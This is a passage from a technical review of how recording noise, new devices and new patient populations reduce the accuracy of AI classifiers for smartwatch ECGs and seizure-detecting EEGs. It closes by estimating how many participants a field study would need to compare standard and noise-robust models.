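| Poor | 19.1% | 11.8% |
| Uninterpretable | 1.1% | unknown |

About a fifth of the recordings were poor or worse. Of the readable recordings, 42% of those with atrial fibrillation were poor, compared with 18% of those without it. A developer should therefore compare the break-even share for sensitivity with 42% and the break-even share for specificity with 18%.

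Part of this difference may come from the rating. Atrial fibrillation removes the small wave before each heartbeat, so the rhythm is harder to identify even without noise. The people the device flagged were also about three years older on average, and ageing skin or a tremor could make their recordings worse.

The share of noisy recordings can also fall with practice. *Performance of a Mobile Single-Lead Electrocardiogram Technology for Atrial Fibrillation Screening* describes a screening programme in Ethiopia in which first attempts without a rhythm result became rarer as recruitment went on, presumably because staff got better at using the device.

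The strength of the noise matters as much as how often it occurs. If a fifth of recordings had the strong portable-device noise from the test by Khunte and colleagues, the overall specificity of their robust detector would be about 7 percentage points higher than that of the standard one. If the same fifth had only the mild muscle noise, the robust detector's specificity would be about half a point lower than the standard one's. Neither the pharmacy ratings nor the counts of unclassified recordings include a signal-to-noise ratio, so they do not show which case is closer to everyday use.

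### Accuracy on watch recordings

In the pooled smartwatch studies, the devices' software detected atrial fibrillation with 86% sensitivity and 94% specificity. Trained readers of the watch ECGs reached 96% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so most of the cases the software missed were visible in the recording. Chance accounted for very little of the variation between studies, so the averages are a poor guide to any one device.

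Sensitivity was 77% in results from 2023 onwards, down from 88% in earlier ones, and specificity was 78%, down from 96%. Iqhrammullah and colleagues write that newer technology improved accuracy, but these figures from their own analysis suggest the opposite. The later studies may have included more difficult patients or counted inconclusive results as errors more often.

How researchers count inconclusive results can greatly affect how accurate a device appears. When the Apple Watch reported atrial fibrillation in the ECGs that patients sent to Ahluwalia and colleagues, it was right 96% of the time. Experts also found atrial fibrillation in 52% of the 342 ECGs that the watch had not classified. With those included, the watch identified only about 70% of the ECGs that showed the condition. Many of the ones it missed were labelled "high heart rate", and 57% of the ECGs with that label showed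 atrial fibrillation.

Patients repeated an unclassified ECG on the same day in 89% of cases, and about 69% of the repeats received a classification. This is encouraging for devices that ask the user for a second recording, although patients in the trial received guidance on recording and had a strong reason to persist.

### A second program on the same recordings

Weidlich and colleagues also ran a neural network from the company PulseAI on the ECGs from all four devices. They counted every inconclusive result as an error.

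| Device | Inconclusive, maker's software | Inconclusive, PulseAI | Sensitivity, maker's software | Sensitivity, PulseAI | Specificity, maker's software | Specificity, PulseAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliveCor KardiaMobile | 17% | 0.5% | 81% | 88% | 77% | 97% |
| Apple Watch 6 | 14% | 0.5% | 81% | 86% | 83% | 95% |
| Fitbit Sense | 16% | 1.5% | 67% | 91% | 82% | 94% |
| Samsung Galaxy Watch3 | 17% | 2.4% | 82% | 86% | 80% | 94% |

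PulseAI's network classified almost every recording and had higher specificity on all four devices. Much of that improvement comes from classifying more recordings, since a program that gives no result for a sixth of healthy people cannot have a specificity much above 83%. The improvement in sensitivity was clear only for the Fitbit, partly because just 60 patients had atrial fibrillation.

Of these field studies, this one comes closest to a side-by-side test of a standard and a robust model, but the two programs are not a matched pair. PulseAI trained its network on more than a million hospital ECGs, using one randomly chosen lead at a time, and the published description mentions no added noise. The makers' programs are proprietary and probably differ in design, training data and how much certainty they require before giving a result. The accuracy figures combine clean and noisy recordings,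 so they give neither c nor g. Two of the ten researchers worked for PulseAI.

A high rate of inconclusive readings is avoidable on a watch. *FDA Clears AI to Fix Wearable ECG Flaws* (Yesil, November 2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared PulseAI's software for compatible consumer wearables. According to Yesil, a prospective study found that the software gave 92% fewer inconclusive readings than the Apple Watch's own software, and had better sensitivity. The clearance concerns accuracy and equivalence to existing products, and does not establish that patients have fewer strokes or live longer.

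### From hospital ECGs to a watch

A weak heart is harder to detect from a watch than an irregular rhythm, because its signs are subtler. The AUROC of 0.88 mentioned at the start comes from an Apple Watch study that enrolled over 2,400 people remotely, according to Pedroso and Khera (2025) in *Leveraging AI-enhanced digital health with consumer devices*. *From wrist to heart* reports that only 421 participants had a suitable watch ECG within 30 days of a heart ultrasound, and only 16 of them had the condition. It gives the AUROC a 95% confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.95. With 16 cases, each missed patient changes sensitivity by about 6 percentage points, so even a substantial difference between a standard and a robust model could go unnoticed.

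The same review describes a more informative 2026 comparison by Lin and colleagues. They trained models on one lead of ordinary hospital ECGs, then tested them on ECGs from another hospital and on recordings from two single-lead devices. Moving to another hospital lowered the AUROC by less than 0.03. The next table shows the device results for detecting a weak heart.

| Recordings | AUROC without adaptation | AUROC after adaptation to the device |
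|---|---|---|
| Hospital ECGs | 0.88 | not applicable |
| Apple Watch | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| QOCA ECG102D | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Changing the device therefore did more harm than changing the hospital. Noise could explain part of the loss, but the devices also have different electrodes and filters, and their users may differ from hospital patients. Further training on recordings from each device recovered about half the loss for the Apple Watch and most of it for the other device, which suggests that much of the difference was consistent enough for a model to learn. Training only on added random noise might not prepare a model for consistent differences, such as a filter that changes the shape of every heartbeat.

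Researchers could measure the trade-off by also running the adapted models on the original hospital ECGs. Any drop in accuracy on those ECGs would be the clean accuracy lost by adapting to the device. The review does not report such a test.

### Seizure detectors on unseen patients

EEG programs lost much more accuracy on new patients. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge for which 19 teams submitted finished seizure detectors. The organisers ran 28 of these on 4,360 hours of private EEG recordings from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre, in which three specialists had marked 398 seizures.

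SeizureTransformer won with an F1 of 0.32. It detected 37% of seizures and raised 1.3 false alarms a day, in a group that had about 2.2 seizures a day. Nearly all the teams had reported much higher scores on data they had chosen themselves.

Three of the detectors that Mohammadi and Zarei audited also took part, so their scores on three collections are available. None of these tests added noise.

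| Detector | F1, TUSZ | F1, Siena | F1, Danish recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | 0.62 | used in training | 0.32 |
| EventNet | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| EEGWaveNet | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The last column is not fully comparable with the others because Mohammadi and Zarei pooled all seizures in a collection, while Dan and colleagues averaged over patients and gave a precision of zero whenever a detector found nothing in a patient. Still, moving to new recordings reduced performance about as much as many of the artificial disturbances in the audit.

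Dan and colleagues think the Danish recordings were difficult partly because they included children and people who could move about with portable equipment. Movement would add noise, but their results suggest that noise was not the main problem. If a few bad stretches of signal had set off all the detectors, the false alarms would have occurred at the same time, but 91% of them were each raised by fewer than a quarter of the detectors. This doesn't rule out noise, since different detectors may react to different artifacts.

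The missed seizures point more clearly to causes other than noise. The median length was 48 seconds for seizures that fewer than a quarter of the detectors found, and 118 seconds for those that more than three quarters found. The seizures that few detectors found were only slightly more likely to happen in the daytime, when people move most. In 15 of the 65 patients, none of the five best detectors correctly identified any seizures. Dan and colleagues attribute this to unusual brain activity in those patients, though they did not measure the noise in each recording.

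The choice of threshold had a large effect too. One team entered three versions of a detector that differed only in threshold. Their sensitivity ranged from 30% to 56%, and their false alarms from 2 to 13 a day. A hospital that compared a standard and a robust detector at badly matched thresholds could easily mistake this effect for a difference in robustness.

### Patients, disease rates and labels

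A classifier's score can also fall when the recordings are equally clean. *Single-lead electrocardiogram Artificial Intelligence model with risk factors detects atrial fibrillation* cites a model that looks for signs of atrial fibrillation in ECGs with a normal rhythm. Its AUROC was 0.80 among people aged 65 and over but only 0.62 in two studies where everyone was 75 or 76. Atrial fibrillation becomes more common with age, so a model can do well in a mixed-age group partly by detecting signs of age in the ECG, which doesn't help when everyone is the same age.

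The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the disease is, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. At the pooled smartwatch sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 94%, 85% of alarms would be correct in a group like the Basel patients, 29% of whom had atrial fibrillation. If only 1% of users had it, 13% of alarms would be correct. Dave, Dave and Moussa (2026), in *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, report a real example, a trial of handheld ECGs in which as few as 5% of automatic alerts were correct before doctors checked them.

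Noise contributes to false alarms. *From wrist to heart* reports that networks that filter out bad stretches of handheld and portable ECGs reduced false alerts for atrial fibrillation by about 22–25%. This roughly indicates the share of false alerts that noise causes, and it suggests that better robustness alone would not prevent most of them. The true share could be higher, because a filter may miss some of the noise.

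Labels can also differ between hospitals. *AI Tremor Models Fail Across Different Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study published in November 2026 that used motion sensors to distinguish essential tremor from dystonic tremor, which look alike but need different treatment. The researchers had 278 recordings of 78 patients from several centres. Within one centre, their models were up to 90.2% accurate, but none of the more than 7,000 signal features examined worked across centres.

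Yesil blames different recording procedures and specialists' inconsistent diagnoses of these tremors. If two centres diagnose the same tremor differently, training with noise cannot make a model right at both. The small number of patients is another likely cause. With 7,000 features and a 5% significance threshold, about 350 useless features would seem to separate the two conditions at any one centre, and few of them would do so elsewhere.

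Most of the pooled smartwatch studies did not report which software version they tested, and an update can alter both the filtering and the classifier. A loss of clean accuracy measured on one version may therefore not apply to the next.

### Running both models on the same recordings

None of these field studies ran a standard network and a noise-trained version of it on the same device recordings. Pedroso and Khera discuss Yale's noise-adapted detector alongside the Apple Watch study, but the two models had different training data and different test subjects, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of noise training.

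The missing test could use raw recordings stored by a device. Researchers could run both models on them later without affecting anyone's care, much as Weidlich and colleagues did with PulseAI's network. They would need an independent diagnosis for each person, such as from a heart ultrasound, and a noise rating for each recording, made by someone who hasn't seen either model's output. Leaving out recordings that the device rejects would bias the result, because a robust model should help most on those.

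The main difficulty is the number of people a study needs. If the two models disagree on 5% of clean recordings and the robust one is 1 point less accurate, a study would need about 3,900 clean recordings, each from a different person, for an 80% chance of detecting that loss. Detecting the same loss in sensitivity would require about 3,900 ill people, which means recording about 78,000 people if 5% of users are ill.

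A large gain on noisy recordings is much easier to detect. If the models disagree on 20% of noisy recordings and the robust one is 10 points more accurate, about 155 noisy recordings are enough. A trial could collect that many from fewer than 800 people if one recording in five were poor, as in the pharmacy study. Field trials of ordinary size could therefore show that a robust model helps with noise long before they could rule out a small loss on clean recordings.
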